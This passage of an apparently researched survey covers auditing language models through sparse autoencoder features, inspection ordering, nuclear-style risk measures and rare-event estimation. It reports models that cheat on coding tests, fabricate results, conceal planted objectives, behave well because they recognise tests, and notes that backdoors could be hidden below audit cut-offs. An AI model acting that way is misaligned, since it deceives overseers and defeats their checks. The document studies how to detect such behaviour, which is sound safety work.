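| Fiction about conflict | below 1,000 | 274 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 573 | 401 |
| Understatement | 322 | 249 |
| Harsh reviews | 316 | 269 |
| First-person narrative | below 1,000 | 573 |

The first four features in the table had the largest effects on behaviour, and all four are in the top 100 of both lists. An auditor could read 100 features in about eight hours. If rank were unrelated to effect among the 1,000 candidates, the chance of finding all four in the first 100 would be about 1 in 10,000. But the steering tests used the 44 prompts, so it is unclear whether an auditor who didn't know about the misalignment would have recognised these features as dangerous, especially as sarcasm looks fairly harmless on a list.

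The toxic persona feature, once found, worked as an early warning of misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad training examples, it became more active when only 5% were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

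### The replication in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models with published dictionaries of about 131,000 or 262,000 features. They compared a model fine-tuned on bad advice with a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, so that changes caused by the subject matter would cancel out. They then read the labels of the 200 features that had risen most in each field.

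Most of these features were about conversation structure, particular tokens or prompt layout. Others were about jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or role-play. The researchers chose about 30 features per model, mostly by their labels, and steered with each one.

| Model | Features steered | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers, best feature | Misaligned answers, worst fine-tuned model |
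|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

In three of the four models, steering with a single feature caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did. But a feature's rank did not predict how much misalignment it caused. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with features drawn at random from the same top 200. Even at the best strength for each feature, these produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. The ranking narrowed the dictionary to a list short enough for people to read, and reading the labels identified the features more likely to cause misalignment.

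This doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, which compares the first 100 features with the next 900. Features with a large change seem worth inspecting, but the size of the change seems to be a poor measure of how dangerous a feature is.

How often a feature fired was no better a guide. Across 23 features that caused misalignment, the correlation between firing rate and the share of misaligned answers was 0.17, which could easily be chance. All 23 had already passed the steering test, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary, but it doesn't support ranking dangerous features by firing rate.

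The Gemma 3 result also allows a rough comparison with the dictionary's built-in order, because Google DeepMind trained that dictionary with nested prefixes. The most damaging feature is number 16,410 of about 262,000. If the published numbering follows the training order, an auditor reading from the start at five minutes per feature would reach it after about 1,370 hours. At the same pace, reading all 200 features on the list for one field would take about 17 hours. This comparison covers only one feature, but nobody seems to have made a systematic one.

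### Feature analysis in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing before release, compares stages of ordinary training, so the behaviour it investigates was not planted. Anthropic identified four SAE features that became stronger on misalignment tests during training. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The model seemed to be getting better at recognising tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

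To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic used 100 staged scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, the model mentioned that it might be in a test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed the four features, six other SAE features and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

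All of these interventions made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten random features led to none. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. Recognising tests therefore explains part of the newer model's good behaviour, but probably not all of it. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

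This is the closest case to a real audit, but the ranking probably wasn't necessary to discover the problem. The model wrote in most of its answers that it was being tested, so anyone who read them would have noticed. The features were more useful for testing whether recognizing the test changed the model's behaviour, but the directions from contrasting prompts could do that without a feature dictionary.

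Anthropic's methods have since changed. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used gradient attribution to identify causally important SAE features. The SAE had features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

In its section on model internals, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder rather than a feature ranking. The autoencoder turns the activation at a token directly into a written description. A Claude-based investigator used it mostly on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. In one transcript, the model claimed to have run simulations of a game, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions at the tokens where it made this claim indicated that it was inventing the results.

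The investigator uses the flagged transcript to decide where to look, and so does not have to rank a dictionary of features. But this method depends on monitoring to find suspicious transcripts, so an auditor looking for behaviour that has not yet appeared needs another way to start.

### Features that separate harmful from harmless text

A ranking can also compare two kinds of text in a single model, as *Safe-SAIL* did with its rewritten queries. *SAFER* applies this idea to the 16,384 features of a reward model's dictionary. If a feature's total strength is h⁺ on preferred answers and h⁻ on rejected ones, its score is

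s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + m)

where m is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. Features with a large score in either direction go to the top.

GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the top 100 features and of 100 random ones. The ratings for the top 100 clustered near the maximum of 5, while those for the random features were spread out. In a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators for more than 80%.

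The researchers kept 32 features and used them to score the reward model's training examples. Reversing the preferences in a small share of the highest-scoring examples made new reward models much worse at judging safety and hardly affected their judgement of ordinary chat. Removing low-scoring examples improved their safety judgements. The 32 features therefore identify examples that matter for safety, although this doesn't show that each feature is labelled correctly.

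The sign of a score can be misleading. The top-ranked feature fires on content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but its positive score means it fired more strongly on preferred answers. It may fire on refusals that mention the harm. An auditor who read only the features associated with rejected answers would have skipped it.

Mutual information is another way to compare the two conditions. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used it to calculate how much information each feature's value gives about whether the model's answer will be harmful. For every layer of three models and each of eight languages, they kept the five features most associated with harmful answers and the five most associated with harmless ones. The selected features were almost uninformative in early layers and usually most informative in late ones.

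Ablating these features changed the rate of harmful answers, but it could also change the language the model answered in, which an auditor who measured only harm would have missed. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that the language change was related to how closely the directions of the safety features matched those of language-specific features.

### How a comparison can raise a rare feature

Comparing two conditions helps with rare features partly because anything common to both cancels out. For example, a punctuation feature that fires equally often before and after fine-tuning has a difference of zero, even if its energy is high.

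A feature that is rare in ordinary text may also be common in one of the conditions. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million in ordinary text and one token in 20 in a misaligned model's answers. If it fires equally strongly in both, its average strength is 50,000 times higher in the answers, so it can reach the top of the list without firing unusually strongly on any token.

If the feature is rare in both conditions, the result depends on the formula. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. A rare feature fires on ten harmful prompts and no harmless ones, while a common feature fires on 600 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Both fire with a strength of 1. For the SAFER score, m is about 8, assuming a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active on each prompt.

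| Ranking rule | Rare feature | Common feature | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength on all prompts | 0.005 | 0.55 | Common |
| Difference in average strength | 0.01 | 0.10 | Common |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.0050 | 0.0073 | Common |
| SAFER score | 0.56 | 0.09 | Rare |

The common feature scores 110 times as high as the rare one on average strength, 10 times as high on the difference and about 1.5 times as high on mutual information. Only the SAFER score ranks the rare feature first, because it divides by the feature's total strength. The log-odds score that Li and colleagues used on safety prompts would also rank it first.

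Ranking features by a plain difference worked for the OpenAI team because the misaligned models misbehaved often on the test prompts. For a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, an auditor would do better to divide the difference by the total.

Dividing by the total also gives more features a high rank by chance. A feature with no connection to harm that fires on ten prompts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing only on harmful ones. If all 16,384 features were like this, about 16 would look perfectly associated with harm. An auditor should therefore repeat the ranking on new prompts before reading the list. No formula can raise the rank of a feature that fires in neither condition, such as one for a backdoor trigger that is missing from the prompts.

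### Comparisons with simpler methods

The strongest evidence against using SAEs for safety work comes from a 2025 research update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a team that had worked extensively on SAEs. They tested whether SAE features could detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by new jailbreaks. They compared this approach with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

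The linear probe was almost perfect, even on new datasets and jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new datasets, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, so the SAE was probably discarding some of the relevant information.

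Auditors should train a probe if they can already name the danger and collect examples of it. Both evaluations that Peng and colleagues review, which covered 113 classification tasks and 500 concepts, support this.

Tests with planted behaviours more closely resemble audits. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue high rewards by illegitimate means and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench*. The count doesn't measure how much SAEs contributed, but Smith and colleagues cite the exercise as an example of the exploratory work for which they still consider SAEs promising.

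*AuditBench* measures the contribution of each tool separately. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

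Feature rankings did help in one case. A model with a hidden bias against AI regulation had features for AI governance and criticism of government among its most active. Using these as leads, the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But with three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE tool returned a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't use this evidence and kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the researchers expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools.

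The benchmark's SAE tool also differs from the rankings that succeeded because it selects the most active features in the suspect model without comparing them with the original Llama model, even though that model is public. Its poor result is therefore evidence against ranking features by how strongly they activate on generic prompts, but much weaker evidence against ranking them by how much they changed from the original model.

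### The case for SAEs as a discovery tool

Peng and colleagues reply that the results on probes concern concepts the researcher supplies, whereas SAEs are best at finding concepts the researcher hasn't specified beforehand. For example, someone asking why a fine-tuned model has become malicious doesn't know which concept to look for, although the answer may be a familiar one, such as sarcasm.

The OpenAI study fits this description because the team knew the models were misaligned but not that sarcastic and villainous characters were involved. Google DeepMind's own experiment contains a smaller example. While training probes, Smith and colleagues noticed from the SAE features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected the data. They say they could plausibly have found this without SAEs, given more time.

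The reply is convincing about probes, which can't be trained without labelled examples, but less so about simpler ways of comparing two models. For example, a researcher can subtract the average activation before fine-tuning from the average afterwards without using a dictionary. *AuditBench* cites work in which an AI agent studied these differences and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

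Much of the success may therefore come from comparing conditions, with the dictionary mainly making the difference easier to read. Wang and colleagues report faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but this is their impression and they did not measure it.

### What case reports leave out

Successful investigations are more likely to be published than failed ones. If ten teams ranked features by change and two found unwanted behaviour, readers might hear only about those two. The published cases therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it fails.

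The published targets may also have been easy. Wang and colleagues point out that the misaligned behaviour they studied was already known, easy to reproduce and easy for a model to grade. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the features behind the misalignment were likely to be among those that changed most. *AuditBench* gives a similar warning about its own models, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations.

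A fault that develops over months of ordinary training would be one of many thousands of changes, most of them intended. Ranking features by how much they changed can still find something relevant in that setting, as it did with the features for test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but test recognition was already evident in the model's answers.

Auditors could use the models in *AuditBench* to measure how often they miss planted behaviours when working from feature rankings. They would rank each model's features by how much they changed from the original Llama, read the top 100 without knowing the planted behaviour, and count how many of the 56 models they diagnosed correctly. Comparing this result with the same test on raw activation differences would show how much the dictionary helps.

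## Setting an inspection order by possible harm

An auditor who wants to find the worst problems soonest should inspect features in decreasing order of the probability of a problem times its severity, divided by inspection time. This rule comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, and it can reverse a ranking by average effect. For a language model, auditors can estimate only inspection time well. Nuclear engineers, who have ranked components for decades, have far better data. Auditors can partly compensate for their poor estimates by dividing their time between several ranked lists and a random sample of the remaining features.

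### The rule from search theory

Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes the basic problem. An object lies in one of n boxes, and each box has its own search time t. A search of the right box finds the object with probability q. To find the object as soon as possible on average, the searcher should always open the box with the highest value of

p q / t

where p is the current probability that the object is in that box. Each failed search lowers p for the box, so the searcher may move on and return to it later. Blackwell and Black solved this problem independently by the mid-1960s.

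The basic problem treats every object as equally worth finding. To add severity, suppose that feature i has a problem with probability Pᵢ and severity Sᵢ, that inspecting it takes time cᵢ, and that the harm grows for as long as the problem goes unnoticed. Take two features, A and B, that are next to each other in the order. Inspecting A first delays B by c_A, which adds an expected harm of P_B S_B c_A. Inspecting B first adds P_A S_A c_B. A should therefore come first if

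P_A S_A / c_A > P_B S_B / c_B

Swapping two neighbouring features doesn't affect when the auditor finishes any other feature, so the best order has no neighbours that break this rule. The same order suits an auditor who may have to stop at any moment, because the auditor will have covered as much expected harm as the time allowed, to within one feature's expected harm.

The "probability of a problem" here is the chance that the feature causes harmful behaviour during deployment. It depends on what the feature does and how often it fires.

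### Three features in reverse order

The numbers below are invented, on a severity scale where 1 is a minor formatting error.

| Feature | Average effect (nats) | Probability of a problem | Severity | Minutes to inspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.01 | 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 0.0002 |
| Flattery | 0.001 | 20% | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Security flaws in code | 0.0000005 | 1% | 10,000 | 50 | 2 |

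In one hour, an auditor who inspects features in order of average effect can finish only the first two, which account for 2% of the expected harm. If the auditor inspects them in order of score instead, the hour is enough to finish the code and flattery features, which account for nearly all of it.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the code feature had a 0.1% chance of causing a problem instead of 1%, it would tie with flattery.

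Inspections can also miss real problems. If an inspection of the code feature has only a 50% chance of revealing one, the feature's score falls to 1. After one inspection that finds nothing, the score for a second is about 0.5, and for a third about 0.25. All three scores are above flattery's 0.2, so the auditor should inspect the code feature three times before looking at flattery.

The rule makes several assumptions that real dictionaries can violate:

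- **Inspecting one feature changes nothing about the others.** In practice, reading one of eleven San Francisco features makes the other ten quicker to read, and finding one harmful feature makes similar ones more suspicious.
- **Harms add up.** A danger that arises only when several harmless-looking features combine gets no score.
- **Repeated inspections fail independently.** A second reading of the same texts would probably miss the same problem, so the auditor should use a different method each time.
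- **Nobody chose where to put the problem.** Someone who plants a backdoor may know which features auditors usually inspect.

Lidbetter's review mainly covers the case where that last assumption fails and an opponent hides the object. If all boxes take equally long to search, the opponent should choose one at random, and the searcher can do no better than open them in random order. With a million features and perfect inspections, the search takes about 500,000 inspections on average. If each inspection catches the problem only half the time, the average rises to 1.5 million. An opponent who knows that an auditor always stops at rank 1,000 can hide a problem below that rank and be certain the audit will miss it. Adding a few random inspections of lower-ranked features removes that certainty.

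### Inputs that auditors lack

Auditors have reasonable estimates of inspection time, such as the half-minute to one minute per judgement that Kim and colleagues measured for simple checks. Severity is harder to estimate before inspection. People can judge how bad a behaviour is, but they learn which behaviour a feature promotes mostly by inspecting it, and until then they have to rely on the feature's label.

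Probability is the hardest input to estimate. There seems to be no published figure for how many features in a typical dictionary promote harmful behaviour, or for how often a reviewer would recognise one. Auditors could measure the recognition rate on models with planted faults, such as those in *AuditBench*.

Rough values may be enough for a useful order because only the ratios between scores matter. Doubling every probability, for example, leaves the order unchanged. If severities range from 1 to 10,000, a reviewer who sorts behaviours into powers of ten will separate most trivial features from the serious ones. Developers could also use these scores to weight the error measure when they train a dictionary.

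### How nuclear plants rank components

A nuclear plant has thousands of pumps, valves and switches, and its engineers can't give them all equal attention. They use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that calculates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) developed ways to use such a model to set priorities for inspections and other safety work.

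Two measures are now standard. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of the present risk that involves the component's failure. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is how many times higher the risk would be if the component had certainly failed:

FV = (R − R_never) / R

RAW = R_failed / R

R is the present risk, R_never is the risk if the component never failed, and R_failed is the risk if it had failed. If the component fails with probability u, and the rest of the plant stays the same, the two are related by

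RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − u)/u

For a given share of the risk, a component that rarely fails therefore has a much higher RAW than one that often fails. Here are two invented components:

| Component | Chance of failure | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable pump | 5% | 0.04 | 1.76 |
| Very reliable valve | 0.001% | 0.0001 | 11 |

The pump causes a noticeable share of the present risk, but losing it completely would not make matters much worse. The valve causes almost none of the risk because it almost never fails, but the plant depends on it.

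The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has let plants relax special requirements on components of low safety significance since 2004. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) is the industry's guide to applying that rule, and plants that follow it can expect a normal NRC review. It flags a component if any one of these holds:

- its FV, summed over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005
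- its RAW is above 2
- the RAW for a shared failure, in which one cause disables several components at once, is above 20.

Neither measure is enough on its own, because each misses components that the other catches. In the example above, FV flags the pump but misses the valve, and RAW flags the valve but misses the pump.

The guideline's example is a valve that can fail in six ways. No single failure mode has an FV above 0.004, but together they add up to 0.011, more than twice the threshold. Losing this valve alone gives a RAW of 1.7, but losing it together with two similar valves gives 54. Auditors have the same reasons to add up the scores of features that share a concept and to ablate related features together.

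The guideline also requires more evidence for a low ranking than for a high one. Before treating a component as unimportant, engineers must vary the model's assumptions, check what the component contributes to the plant's layers of protection, and consult an expert panel. The panel can raise a component's category, but can't lower it if the main analysis has flagged the component. When a single exaggerated risk dominates the total, the engineers recalculate the measures without it, much as Delisle and Tan set aside the dominant direction before ranking features.

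The thresholds are partly arbitrary. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter of advice to the NRC, cites applications that rated a component "high" only if its FV was above 0.1, its RAW was above 100, or it had both an FV above 0.005 and a RAW above 2. Under these thresholds, neither the pump nor the valve in the table would be rated high. The committee also warned that the measures are only as good as the risk model, and that a group of components can be important even when no single component in it is.

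### Ablation and steering as the two measures

If we treat a feature's firing as the equivalent of a component's failure, ablation resembles FV because it shows how much of the present harm depends on the feature. Steering resembles RAW because it shows how much worse the harm could get.

Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's answers is harmful. One feature fires in one answer in 10 million and makes a tenth of those answers harmful. Ablating it would remove 0.1% of the harmful answers, a change too small to detect in any practical test. If the feature had the same effect in all answers, steering with it would make harmful answers 10,000 times as common. An auditor who applied the nuclear rule would flag a feature that scored high on either measure.

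For this purpose, the auditor must count harmful outputs, because the usual ablation scores include every change in the model's predictions.

Nuclear risk software drops accident sequences below a cut-off frequency, and if it then calculates RAW from the shortened list, it can underrate very reliable components. To avoid this, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline suggests rerunning the whole model with the component out of action. Auditors can likewise avoid underrating features that never fired on the test texts by steering the model with them.

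However, valves can fail in a real plant, whereas steering can push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. The steered feature may be stronger than it ever is naturally, or active alongside features that don't normally occur with it. Harmful output under steering is a reason to investigate a feature, but it doesn't show that the model would produce that output without steering. Keeping the feature's strength within the range seen on real text reduces the problem, except for features that have never fired and so have no known range.

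Nuclear engineers also have better inputs. By 2005, US plants had run for over 2,700 reactor-years, which gave engineers failure rates for many kinds of equipment. They also have a model of how failures combine to cause an accident, and auditors have nothing comparable for language models.

### What a random sample says about the rest

Whatever order auditors choose, they will leave most features uninspected. A random sample shows how many of those could still be harmful.

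Suppose an auditor spends 250 hours checking 3,000 features chosen at random from a million and finds none harmful. If 0.1% of the dictionary were harmful, the chance of missing every harmful feature would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 harmful features. This bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the sample size, and it also applies to features that never fire. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen.

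Tighter bounds take far more work:

| Number of harmful features to rule out, with 95% confidence | Random features to inspect, all harmless | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 3,000 | 250 |
| 100 or more | 29,500 | 2,460 |
| 10 or more | 259,000 | 21,600 |
| 1 or more | 950,000 | 79,200 |

A random sample therefore can't justify the claim that an audit is complete. It supports a narrower statement, such as "we read these 3,000 features in full, and probably fewer than about 1,000 of the million are harmful".

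Even this bound holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful feature they read. If they recognise only half, it doubles to 2,000. The bound also covers only individual features in the dictionary, so it excludes concepts that have no feature and dangers that come from combinations of features. It limits the number of harmful features but not their severity, and one feature could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

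The upper bound is also a poor estimate for later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when someone reuses it in a decision, and recommends an estimate that uses all the available information. If the auditor starts by treating every possible share of harmful features as equally likely, the best estimate after 3,000 harmless features is about 0.033%, or 330 features in the dictionary. Using 0.1% as the probability in the search rule instead would triple the priority of the uninspected features and take time from better leads.

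### Splitting the budget

Suppose an auditor has 500 hours, enough to review 6,000 features. The auditor can choose features from the top of a ranking by average effect, from lists that come from contrasts between two models or two kinds of text, or from the remaining features, called the tail. The table compares four ways of dividing the time among these sources. It assumes three faults, each in a single feature. One ranks 800th by average effect, one ranks 150th on a contrast list, and one is somewhere in the tail. It also assumes that reviewers recognise each fault if they read its feature. Reviewing 2,000 contrast features covers the first 200 on each of ten lists.

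| Features read (top / contrasts / random) | Chance of finding the high-ranked fault | Chance of finding the contrast fault | Chance of finding the tail fault | Harmful features the random sample still allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | no bound |
| 0 / 0 / 6,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 500 |
| 2,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 / 2,000 / 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 1,000 |

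The example favours the mixed budgets because it puts one fault in each place. But it also shows that random inspection almost never finds a particular rare feature, even when it uses the whole budget. Random inspection is mainly useful for estimating and bounding how many harmful features remain, so the auditor can choose a random sample large enough to give the bound that the final report needs.

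The auditor can then use the search rule to divide the remaining time, always reading from whichever list has the higher-scoring next feature. Contrast lists should probably come first, since the OpenAI team's four most damaging features all came within the first 100 on two such lists. The top of the average ranking contains many harmless features, but a harmful one there would affect a large share of the model's output. Screening that list by label first would save time, but the auditor might trust a wrong label.

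### Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

Several recent methods estimate the probability of outputs too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. They tested methods on tokens that three small models produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They established the true rates with about 4 billion samples, then limited each method to the equivalent of 65,536 model runs.

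The better methods used importance sampling, which draws samples from a changed distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples show the event, and each of those 100 is 100,000 times as likely under the changed distribution as under the original. Each then counts as 1/100,000 of an event, so together they count as 0.001 events. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives an estimated probability of one in a million.

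Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which may be impossible if the trigger is a secret password. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's activations. One method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling, and it doesn't need to find a trigger.

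Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens. Their own method, which works towards the event through a series of less extreme levels, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They conclude that the best choice depends on how serious it would be to miss a failure. An estimate of zero would remove a feature from an inspection order, so auditors have reason to prefer the high estimates, even though these would rank the rarest behaviours too high.

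Importance sampling also works with steering. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steered models towards harmful answers, then reweighted the answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The main weakness of steering as a test is that it can produce answers the original model would practically never give, but reweighting gives those answers almost no weight. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often but moves the steered model further from the original, which can make the estimate less accurate, so they searched for the strength that worked best.

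Their results also show that a few samples can miss harmful behavior. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Small changes in wording could raise the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights instead of steering it, and doesn't need examples of the event to start with. It tests the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on two small models. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That precision would be enough to sort behaviours into rough groups.

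### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour being tested for. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, to extend the trend among the ten highest probabilities to the larger set.

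The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the behaviour's highest probability on any query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000. A behaviour that looks negligible in a small test could therefore become likely for some query in a large deployment.

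Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts rely on users sending the same kinds of queries as those in the test, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt.

The forecasts can also guide how testers spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write attack prompts. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

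### Which missing inputs these methods could supply

These methods estimate how often a model shows a given behaviour, but the search rule requires a probability for each feature. An auditor could estimate the rate of harmful answers with a feature intact and again with it ablated. The difference would give the feature's share of the present risk, like FV. This could work for a feature that causes a large part of the harm, but if each estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, it can't detect a feature that causes 0.1% of the harm.

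The methods also need a test for the behaviour, so they can't estimate the rate of a danger that nobody has described. They are most useful after an inspection has raised a suspicion. For example, if a feature seems to promote security flaws, the auditor can estimate how often the model writes them and decide whether to spend another 50 minutes on the feature.

Auditors have to estimate the chance that an uninspected feature is harmful by inspecting others like it. If 3 of 3,000 randomly chosen features turned out to be harmful, they could start with a probability of 0.1% for each of the rest. They could also estimate a separate starting probability for each group of labels, such as code, fiction and formatting, but 3 harmful features are too few to divide among groups. Pooling counts from several models would improve the estimates, provided the auditors used the same definition of harm.
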